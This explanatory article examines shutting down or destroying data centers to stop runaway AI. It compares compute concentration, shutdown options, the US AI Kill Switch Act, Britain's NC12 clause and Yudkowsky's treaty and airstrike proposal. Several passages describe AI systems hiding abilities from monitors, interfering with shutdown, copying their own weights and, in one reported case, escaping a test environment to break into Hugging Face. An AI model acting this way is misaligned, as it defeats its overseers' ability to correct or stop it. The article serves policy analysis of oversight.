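# Shutting down or destroying data centers as a last resort against runaway AI

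## Why AI might be stopped by switching off data centers

Shutting down data centers is one proposed response to runaway AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and operators did not intend and that they can no longer reliably correct or stop. AI models run on physical machines that need electricity, so cutting the power, or disabling or destroying the machines, stops whatever is running on them. Proposals range from an order to switch off a single model to a military strike on a data center, and most supporters of the harsher measures treat them as a last resort. The popular term "kill switch" refers to a technical means of stopping an AI system and, loosely, to a government's legal power to order its use.

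### What an AI system runs on

"Compute" is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Nearly all of it comes from specialized chips. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. Most of these chips sit in data centers. The UK government's March 2026 policy paper *Data centres* defines a data center as a hall for housing, connecting and operating computing equipment, plus the electricity supply, cooling, security and resilience systems that support the hall.

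Developers train a model by using chips to process enormous quantities of text, images or other data. The chips adjust a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's outputs improve. The weights fit in a file, and anyone who has a copy and enough chips can run the model. During this process, called inference, the chips load the weights, take in a question or an instruction, and calculate a response.

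An AI model can write code or operate another computer only while a powered machine is running it. This is as true of a rogue system as of an ordinary chatbot, which is why switching off data centers might stop a runaway AI. But cutting the power does not erase the file that stores the model's weights, and that file is easy to copy.

A large training run uses many thousands of chips at once. Running a single copy of a finished model takes perhaps a few dozen, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Companies still use a great deal of compute for inference, which means running finished models, because they run so many copies at once. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and training on one side and inference for around a billion users on the other, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users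 explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates who owns and uses the world's AI hardware.

### The argument in four premises

1. Advanced AI needs a great deal of compute. Sastry and colleagues could point to a decade in which the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months while their abilities grew. The doubt concerns what happens after training, when a single copy needs little hardware, and whether smaller models will catch up. This is part of the dispute over AI that has already spread widely.
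2. That compute sits in a small number of visible, power-hungry places. The dispute over spread bears on this too, since hidden sites are not visible and personal computers are not few.
3. Someone can reach those places. People disagree about whether officials could decide in time, what authority they should hold at home, and whether anyone would believe a threat against a site in another country.
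4. Stopping the machines stops the danger. Here the quarrel is over what a power cut or a strike physically achieves, and whether copies of the model survive elsewhere.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI might cause a civilizational catastrophe, lists three conditions for a simple shutdown to work. Someone must identify the danger in time, the dangerous activity must stay within accessible components, and the interruption must not create a greater hazard. The four premises don't cover the last condition. Even if all four are true, a shutdown could still be a mistake because, as the UK government points out, data centers also hold patient records, email and financial systems.

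Most positions in this debate concern which data centers a government can shut down. Some legislators have drafted bills for a last-resort power, the legal authority for a government to order an AI system or data center shut down in an emergency. They want to ensure that their governments can do this within their own borders. Supporters of a treaty backed by force would extend that ability to data centers abroad. Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, think the great powers can already disable data centers abroad. Skeptics tend to doubt that being able to shut down data centers would be enough to stop a runaway AI.

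### How concentrated AI compute is

The claim about few and visible places is the easiest of the four to check against data. Most of the figures are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that this unit compares a chip's peak speed on a standard kind of calculation with that of Nvidia's H100 chip, so a million chips each 2.3 times as fast as an H100 count as 2.3 million.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records, as of October 2026, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) counts by owner instead and estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by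 then, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total AI compute. The estimates are therefore least certain for China, where an outside power would find it hardest to order a shutdown.

Ownership is even more concentrated among companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, with Google alone owning about 25%. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from such companies, so the company that built a dangerous model is often not the one that can unplug it. American companies also often build data centers abroad, so the owner's nationality is not enough to tell where the chips are.

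Shutting down every machine used by the five leading AI developers would leave well over half of the world's AI compute running. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 are about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These total 6.1 million, while Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. Epoch AI likewise concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

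At the level of single sites, Epoch AI's public database listed these as the largest by power in late November 2026:

| Data center | Owner | Power capacity of computing hardware | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
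| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, has a power capacity of 1,246 megawatts. Sites of this kind typically average 60–80% of capacity, so its computing hardware would draw about 750 to 1,000 megawatts, before cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives the city of San Diego's average power use as about 800 megawatts, and warns that about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. China has at least one large site on record, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

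The largest AI data centers are few and very hard to hide. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing hardware, and the five in the table account for 28% of it. Epoch's researchers find these sites with satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and a government with its own intelligence services could presumably do better. But in September 2026, when the database covered 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put their share of global AI compute at only 44%. The other 56% was in places Epoch had not catalogued, including many smaller or older ones, since the project concentrates on recent sites planned for about 100 megawatts or more.

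Observers may also be able to see a building without knowing what it is used for. The United States has 5,427 data centers of all kinds, by Stanford HAI's count. Sastry and colleagues noted that most data centers host ordinary computing alongside AI, and that satellite images don't show which models are running inside. They added that an owner could hide a site underground or within another industrial facility, though they knew of no underground AI supercomputer when they wrote.

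### Seven ways to stop an AI

"Shutting it down" can mean at least seven things, listed here in rough order of severity.

1. Stopping one model. The operator ends the program and revokes its permissions, and everything else in the building carries on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates this kind of measure as practical and effective for a model on known infrastructure.
2. Cutting off a customer. A cloud company, which rents out computing capacity, can refuse to serve a particular client. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that such companies act as enforcers against customers who break the rules. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, this measure could reach even the leading developers.
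3. Powering down a building. Whoever possesses the chips can disconnect them from the network or the electricity supply. This stops the work of every other customer in the building as well.
4. Disabling chips remotely. An authority would use a mechanism built into the chip to switch it off from a distance.
5. Cyber sabotage. A state interferes with a rival's project through its computer systems, secretly at first and then openly.
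6. A kinetic strike, which is a physical military attack on a data center or on the power plant that feeds it.
7. Measures against whole networks. These are for an AI with copies in so many places that no list of buildings would cover them.

The technology for these measures is at very different stages. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) surveyed it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that favors halting the race to superhuman AI. The paper judged shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" as long as the AI stays inside data centers. It gave its highest grade for readiness to controls applied at the data center, including kill switches for chips. Enforcement through features built into the chips got the lowest grade, reserved for ideas without a working prototype. Remote disabling was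 therefore still largely a proposal in mid-2025, although it sounds milder than a cyberattack, which states could already carry out.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a series of escalating measures that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and kinetic attacks to broader hostilities. They consider kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary" because they expect the earlier measures to be enough. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined shutting down the global internet, using the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and deploying specialized AI tools against the rogue system. Barnett and colleagues could not say whether any shutdown was technically feasible for an AI that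 had spread across personal computers.

The options on this list differ mainly in whose cooperation they need. An operator can stop a model, cut off a customer or power down a building, either voluntarily or because a court or government orders it. Sabotage and military strikes don't need the owner's consent, which is why they dominate discussion of what one state might do to another. But destroying a data center with a missile does no more to stop a copy of the model in another city than having the staff turn off the power.

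*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which sets out stages of response to such an emergency, holds that an out-of-control system may survive containment without being destroyed, provided it can no longer operate freely. It also sets the demanding condition that responders must end the system's ability to spread both locally and globally.

### Stopping a training run and stopping a running model

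A training run is a single large target because it needs a big cluster of chips for a long time. Shutting down the cluster stops the training. If authorities do this before the model has acquired dangerous abilities, they won't have to search for a finished model.

Such a shutdown only delays the danger. Developers save partly trained weights during training, so the owner can resume when the power returns or move the job to another cluster. A competitor can also begin a similar run. The length of the delay depends on who controls the chips afterward, which is why the plans Barnett and colleagues reviewed rely so heavily on tracking chips and monitoring data centers. The shutdown can also come too late without anyone realizing it. Sastry and colleagues warned that a model used only inside its developer's company might have access to private code and even its own weights. A system the public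 has never seen may therefore have had a chance to copy itself elsewhere before the shutdown.

A model that is already running is hard to stop because of the number of copies. Stopping a training run may require disabling only one site, but stopping a running model completely requires disabling every machine that holds and runs the weights. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues put the power draw of an eight-chip Nvidia server at 10.2 kilowatts. A single copy running on a few dozen chips would need four of these servers, which would draw about 41 kilowatts, or roughly one thirty-thousandth of the capacity of Colossus 2. Today's models may need more or less than that, but nobody will find a load of that size by looking for cooling towers on a satellite image.

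A shutdown that misses some copies can still help. An AI confined to a few dozen chips can do far less at once than one with a million, which gives responders time to look for the remaining copies. Stopping training and stopping inference call for different preparation. Barnett and colleagues observe that once someone has trained a dangerous system, limits on training become less relevant and governments have to concentrate on inference. They treat post-training, in which developers adapt a finished model with further training, as a separate case. It can take much less compute than the original run, so someone with stolen or published weights might make a model more dangerous without using a large data center.

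Halting every copy of a model would not remove what it had already produced. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a case in which other people and systems have acted on a model's outputs before anyone intervenes. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a model that designs a new pathogen. The design can keep circulating after every machine running the model has been switched off.

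## The view that governments should hold a tested shutdown power

Data center operators can cut off a misbehaving model. Supporters of a last-resort power point out that no one is required to be ready to do this quickly, and that a government might have no clear authority to order it. They want legislators to settle both matters before an emergency.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, sets out the backers' arguments. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said "no law guarantees" that the companies with the most powerful models can shut one down when it malfunctions or slips out of human control. Lieu wanted the federal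 government to have "clear authority and process" for stopping rogue models. Moran thinks AI should keep advancing, and described the bill as a way to keep people in control of what they build.

The bill's backers differ on how bad things could get. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, called it a step in the right direction but said the risk of human extinction needs more work. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network made a commercial argument instead. He compared the ability to stop AI agents to brakes, which let cars go fast, and said developers who have it will be able to sell their agents into riskier markets. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is weaker evidence of whether voters would want an official to shut down a service they rely on.

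The British campaign has relied more on national defense arguments. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worked with ControlAI on an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. He thought coordinated cyberattacks on infrastructure and superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike, and told *The Telegraph* that "the gap between these threats and our preparedness is untenable" (quoted in ControlAI, *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). Members of the House of Lords later took up the proposal as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*).

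Governments already have some power to shut down AI systems. Lieu's office recounts that the US Department of Commerce used an export law, "awkwardly", to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their advanced hacking abilities. In June 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, described the Fable 5 decision more narrowly, as a withdrawal of foreign nationals' access (*Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, transcript, Westminster Brief, 2026). Grid operators can also disconnect large customers in a power shortage. But these powers were designed for other purposes. Export law governs which foreigners may have a technology, so it is poorly suited to making an American company stop running a model at home.

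### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The bill covers any AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices. Because the threshold is based on market prices, a developer that owns its chips can't avoid it by citing its own low costs.

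The bill covers a company only if it operates such a system or a product built on one, offers it to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it, counting affiliates, in the previous calendar year. A company that uses or offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes is exempt. Because the $500 million test uses the previous year's revenue, a well-funded newcomer could release a very capable first model and have no duties under the act until the following year. However, the Secretary would revise both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward, so the dollar figures could change. The revisions would take into account a system's capabilities and how its developer makes the weights available.

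Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk
- shut the system down.

These are the mildest measures anyone proposes, equivalent to stopping one model or cutting off one customer. The bill gives no power over a whole building and does not mention stopping a training run, although a lawyer might argue that "shut down" includes it.

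The Secretary must also consider requiring a graduated set of measures for companies to use when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company might slow the model down, reduce its compute, disable one of its abilities, suspend it, or move whatever depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The backup may matter most in practice, because an official will hesitate to stop a model if a hospital or bank depends on it and has nothing to fall back on. The Secretary must also weigh the risk that using these measures might disrupt critical infrastructure, and could decide not to require them.

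The emergency power depends on a "covered incident", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
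- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions without authorization and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behavior, or in other structured testing.

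After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may determine that an incident has happened and order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model weights and the system's operating data, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Officials then verify this by audit or inspection. Keeping the weights lets investigators find out what went wrong, but it also means that the order stops the system without destroying it, so someone still has to guard the weights.

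The bill's trigger for an emergency order is narrower than some supporters suggest. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the text, an emergency order requires a finding that a covered incident "has occurred", while a credible risk triggers only the graduated measures that companies might have to build.

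This matters less than it might seem, because three of the four kinds of incident involve no deaths or damage. Catching a model hiding from its monitor would be enough. But it does matter for one of the cases that Lieu's office gives as a reason for the bill, that of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The concern there was what the models were able to do, and a dangerous ability isn't a covered incident until the system uses it. People would also argue over whether the testing exemption covers the office's other example, an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

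The bill also leaves a gap for systems that a company uses only internally. It covers companies that make "such technology" available to third parties, so a developer that used its model only in-house would be outside it, however capable the model. The text is ambiguous about a company that sells one large model and keeps a stronger one for internal research. The definition of the technology mentions only the cost of computing power, which suggests the internal model is included, but the definition of the company ties its duties to technology it offers to others. This ambiguity matters given Sastry and colleagues' warning about internal models.

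A company that objects to an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The order stays in force in the meantime, so a company that was wrongly shut down could wait a week for its first reply. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order.

Breaking the act's rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and violating the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it could not hold out for long, though a much larger company could. The Secretary can impose these fines only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue. But the bill gives officials no authority to enter a building and turn anything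 off, so if a company refused outright, the government would have to rely on fines and the courts.

The bill also doesn't require anyone to test the shutdown in advance. Companies must maintain the capability, and officials check afterward that an order was carried out. The Secretary could perhaps require drills by rule, but under the bill as drafted, the first full test might come during an emergency.

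### The British clause on last-resort powers

Sobel's amendment, which was meant to add a way of turning data centers off, deals with rehearsal directly. He attached it to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for operators of essential services. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords that data centers above the bill's thresholds would become essential services themselves, so the bill's main purpose is to keep data centers running.

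The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let ministers write regulations under which the Secretary of State could order an AI system, or a whole data center, to shut down. It calls these "last-resort powers". The powers would exist only if ministers made those regulations, which the amendment permits but does not require. The amendment lists 11 other sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

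An emergency exists only if the Secretary of State has reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system, acting autonomously or not, has caused or contributed to a security or operational compromise of a relevant network or information system. The Secretary of State must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the compromise is reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. A minister could therefore act on a reasonable belief, without a finding of fact, and before anyone had been hurt. The minister could also act against a person's misuse of AI as well as against a system that had escaped control.

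But the clause belongs to a cybersecurity bill, and some AI emergencies have nothing to do with cybersecurity. If a model designed a dangerous pathogen at a user's request and no network was compromised, the definition wouldn't be met. The US bill has a different gap. If the model did what its operator wanted, there may be no unintended conduct for the Secretary to act on.

The power over entire data centers goes well beyond anything in the US bill. It would be useful if officials knew which building an attack was coming from but not which model was responsible, or if they didn't trust the operator's software controls. But every other customer in the building would lose service too. The clause doesn't require a shutdown to be proportionate, although the High Court could presumably consider whether it was.

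If ministers made the regulations, they would have to require operators of data centers that train or run AI to install the equipment needed to comply with a shutdown direction. Operators would also have to provide secure communication channels for the Secretary of State and hold regular emergency exercises to check that they could receive a direction and carry it out safely. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

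The exercises make this a *tested* power. A drill might reveal that nobody answers the secure line at night, or that a supposedly isolated system keeps running at another site. It would also give the operator some idea of which services fail when the electricity is cut, which is hard to learn from a written plan.

An operator that neglected these duties would commit an offense. If the Secretary of State reasonably believed that an offense had been committed, was being committed or might be about to be, the regulations could allow officials to close the premises and turn off the systems themselves. They would then have to give the operator written notice and explain its right to go to the High Court, which could cancel or change the requirements and order compensation. The US bill does not provide for compensation.

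Within seven days of giving a shutdown direction, the Secretary of State would have to lay a report before Parliament giving the reasons, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in both Houses. A report on possible causes of AI emergencies would also be required every six months. It would have to cover systems that can "escape human oversight", including those described as superintelligent AI. This wording only describes a topic for the report, and no power or duty elsewhere in the clause depends on it, though ControlAI suggests that it could be the first definition of superintelligence in law.

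### What became of the clause in Parliament

The Commons considered NC12 on June 16, 2026, in a large group of amendments on subjects ranging from food supply to Chinese-made components. The bill completed its Commons stages that day and went to the Lords on June 17 without the clause. By late August, Lord Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat), Baroness Kidron (independent) and Baroness Harding (Conservative) had tabled a new version.

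Their text, in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), has a nearly identical title but extends the duties to "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale. A developer that rents its chips would therefore have to install equipment and hold drills, as would the data center operator it rents from. The text also adds a penalty of up to two years in prison for failing to meet the requirements for equipment, channels, exercises and reopening. It does not list defying the shutdown direction as a separate offense, though regulations on compliance might cover it.

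The Lords text also closes a gap in Sobel's version. NC12 applied to AI that a data center made available to many people in the United Kingdom or to essential services. The Lords text adds compromises caused by any AI system "operating from data centres". This would include a model that a company used only for its own research, if the model had compromised a relevant network. On this point the Lords clause is clearer than the US bill. However, the new penalty provision shifted the numbering, and the peers did not update all the cross-references, so the right to seek relief in the High Court points to the wrong subsections.

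The same peers proposed a separate clause to prevent such an emergency. The AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, would have to approve certain AI products as incapable of crossing a series of red lines before anyone could offer them in the United Kingdom. The red lines include evading human oversight or shutdown, and copying themselves or acquiring computing resources without human direction, to an extent that threatens the data they hold. Clement-Jones also proposed letting the institute inspect frontier systems and require their suspension if they failed its safety standards. The state could then intervene after a failed inspection, whereas under both shutdown schemes it would have to wait for something to go wrong.

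A Lords committee examined the bill on September 1 and 3, according to the UK Parliament's page on the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Committees of this kind don't hold votes, so the clause could advance there only if nobody objected. But the government rejected the kill switch, arguing mainly that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, as reported in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The Lords were due to vote on the proposal at the bill's next stage in late November.

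Ministers were open to some powers of this sort. In early September they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. The government had also proposed a power to give "vendor-related directions", set out in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026). If goods or services from a supplier in any country created a national security risk, the Secretary of State could order an operator of an essential service to stop using them, or to remove, disable or modify them. The government could keep the order secret, and could skip consultation if national security required it.

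That amendment doesn't mention AI, but "services" is broad enough to include a model that a British power company uses over the internet. The government could then cut the model off from the power company, but it could not make the developer stop running it. It could therefore protect British customers from a dangerous system, but the system would continue to serve everyone else.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the government tabled an amendment on October 19 to help it learn how AI cybersecurity incidents occur and prevent repeats. Detailed regulations and industry consultation would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that a new government clause from the same month would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.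 Inspections could help ministers recognize an emergency sooner, but ministers would still need separate legal authority to end it.

### How the two schemes compare

| | US AI Kill Switch Act | UK clause NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Companies that offer very large AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them | Operators of data centers used for AI; the Lords version adds large-scale AI providers |
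| What officials could stop | An AI system, or some users' access to it | An AI system or an entire data center |
| Trigger | A finding that a covered incident "has occurred" | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has contributed to a network compromise posing a catastrophic risk |
| Preparation | Technical ability to stop the system | Equipment, secure channels and regular drills |
| Report to legislature | Required, no deadline | Within seven days, with a debate to follow |
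| Challenge | Petition within 48 hours, which does not suspend the order; appeals court within 60 days | High Court, after officials close premises or turn off systems; compensation possible |
| Penalties | Up to $20 million a day | Criminal offense; up to two years in prison in the Lords version |
| Can officials turn systems off themselves? | No | Yes, if regulations allow it |

The US bill applies to the company that controls the model, while the original British clause applies to the company that controls the data center, which is often a different company. An American official working with a cooperative developer could stop one model everywhere the developer runs it, with little harm to anyone else. If the developer had lost control of its own software, the official would want to be able to turn to the data center's operator, and the US bill doesn't clearly provide for that. The Lords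 version comes closest to covering both, but only some of the relevant data centers are in Britain.

### California's earlier attempt

California had already come close to requiring an off switch by law. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build in the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training, the model and any modified versions. The requirement covered only what the developer controlled, which mattered for open-weight models because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

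SB 1047 would have similarly required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run a model. By covering training and cluster operators, it went further than the AI Kill Switch Act, which has no explicit duty to stop training and is aimed at companies that offer AI systems. However, it would not have given an official the power to order a shutdown in an emergency.

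Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that regulating models by their size and cost might give the public false confidence, since smaller specialized models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents, including a loss of control that causes death or injury, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, also requires safety plans and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Neither law includes the vetoed bill's shutdown duty, which the AI Kill Switch Act would impose at the federal level.

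### Powers in the European Union and China

The European Union already has some of this authority, though its lawmakers designed it mainly as product regulation. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

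A recall order could take a dangerous model away from European customers. But the law contains no emergency procedure like the British one, with a secure line to the data center and a rehearsed plan for cutting the power. It also largely exempts research and development done before a product reaches the market, so the Commission might have no power over an unreleased model in a laboratory. A separate article requires high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to let a human overseer interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. In July 2026 *The National Law Review* reported that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Even then, the person using the system will control the button, and an official outside the building will not be able to press it.

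China has broader emergency powers and has published less about how it would apply them to AI. Its general national emergency response plan, revised in 2025, lists AI among the risks that officials should monitor but gives no procedure for switching off a model. Under the country's Cybersecurity Law, the State Council, China's cabinet, can approve temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area to deal with a major security incident. That could isolate a data center while leaving its machines running. The government would probably have little trouble getting a domestic company to turn off its machines, even without a specific statute. Outsiders can't tell from the published rules who would give the order or whether anyone has practiced carrying it out.

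### Microsoft's commitment to stoppable models

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models, which *THE Journal* described in "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control". The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. In October Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, *The Next Web* reported. He said that an authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

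Nadella was describing an external control, which should work regardless of the model's inclinations. The code mostly covers the model's own behavior, and Microsoft had not yet used it in training when it published the draft. The company plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Training a model to accept shutdown would make an emergency less likely, but a runaway AI is by definition one whose training has not worked as intended. Supporters of legislation would add that Microsoft can rewrite its code whenever it likes. Microsoft also owns some of the world's largest data centers, and its code covers only its own models, not the other companies' models that run there.

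## The view that a treaty should be enforced, if all else fails, by destroying data centers

A national kill switch can do little about a model that remains available abroad, as British ministers objected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from the same problem and concludes that a ban on building superhuman AI must cover every country, including those that refuse to sign it, and that governments must be ready to destroy a data center that breaks it.

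Eliezer Yudkowsky made the proposal in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, an article for *TIME* magazine in March 2023. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training large models, and he thought six months was far too short.

### The argument in *TIME*

Yudkowsky's main premise is that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like present methods, everyone will die. He argued that engineers could not learn from this failure, as they normally do, because nobody would survive it. AI research had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 abilities, and he thought that making a superhuman system safe could easily take half as long. He therefore concluded that the halt would have to be indefinite.

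The treaty would also have to be worldwide, because an AI that kills everyone would do so wherever it was developed. Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, end all large training runs and track every chip sold. They would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, then lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. Governments and militaries would not be exempt. He was tempted to allow AI trained solely on problems in biology, but would have dropped that exception if it complicated the agreement at all.

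The last step applies when a country outside the agreement builds a large cluster. Yudkowsky wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war less than a breach of the halt. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to say openly that they would run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

Anyone who wants a halt to last for decades needs some way to deal with countries that won't join, even if they aren't certain of doom. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.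 But an airstrike isn't the only way to deal with holdouts, and Scher and colleagues expect influence, trade benefits and sanctions to bring in nearly all of them.

### What he did and did not propose

Yudkowsky proposed that states use force to protect an agreement already in operation. Some readers thought he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He replied on Twitter that he meant conventional strikes, and that the nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the country whose data center was destroyed. He supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

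Others accused Yudkowsky of inciting violence by individuals. The accusation became more serious in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* connects two incidents that month to a long history of attacks on people and equipment blamed for technological disruption. Yudkowsky condemned such attacks that month in his essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argued that lawful force is predictable, so people can avoid it by obeying the rules, but that nobody can plan around violence by strangers.

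He also argued that individual violence would not work, because someone who attacked a single data center would leave all the others running. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it would have bought. Shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because the remaining researchers would reach the same result slightly later.

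A government that bombed one data center while the rest of the world kept training larger models would achieve little more than an individual attacker would. In Yudkowsky's proposal, a strike makes sense only once a ban has stopped everyone else.

*You Can't Trust Violence* also opposes attacks by individuals and defends enforcement by the state. Liron Shapira said in a 2026 debate that force as a last resort is standard for any strictly enforced rule. But a reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that states can be capricious too, and cited the English Parliament's war against Charles I as a case in which the rebels had the better claim to be upholding the law. Whether force under a treaty would be predictable depends on how the treaty is written and who decides that someone has broken it.

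### From a magazine article to a draft treaty

Later in 2023, Miotti put the idea of a ceiling on training into treaty language in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. His draft also called for tested emergency response plans and for negotiations to create an international agency to enforce the cap.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis, as quoted by The Decoder, is that if any group builds artificial superintelligence with current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They propose international monitoring of anyone with more than eight of the best chips of 2024. They also accept that states might have to bomb unregistered data centers despite a risk of nuclear war.

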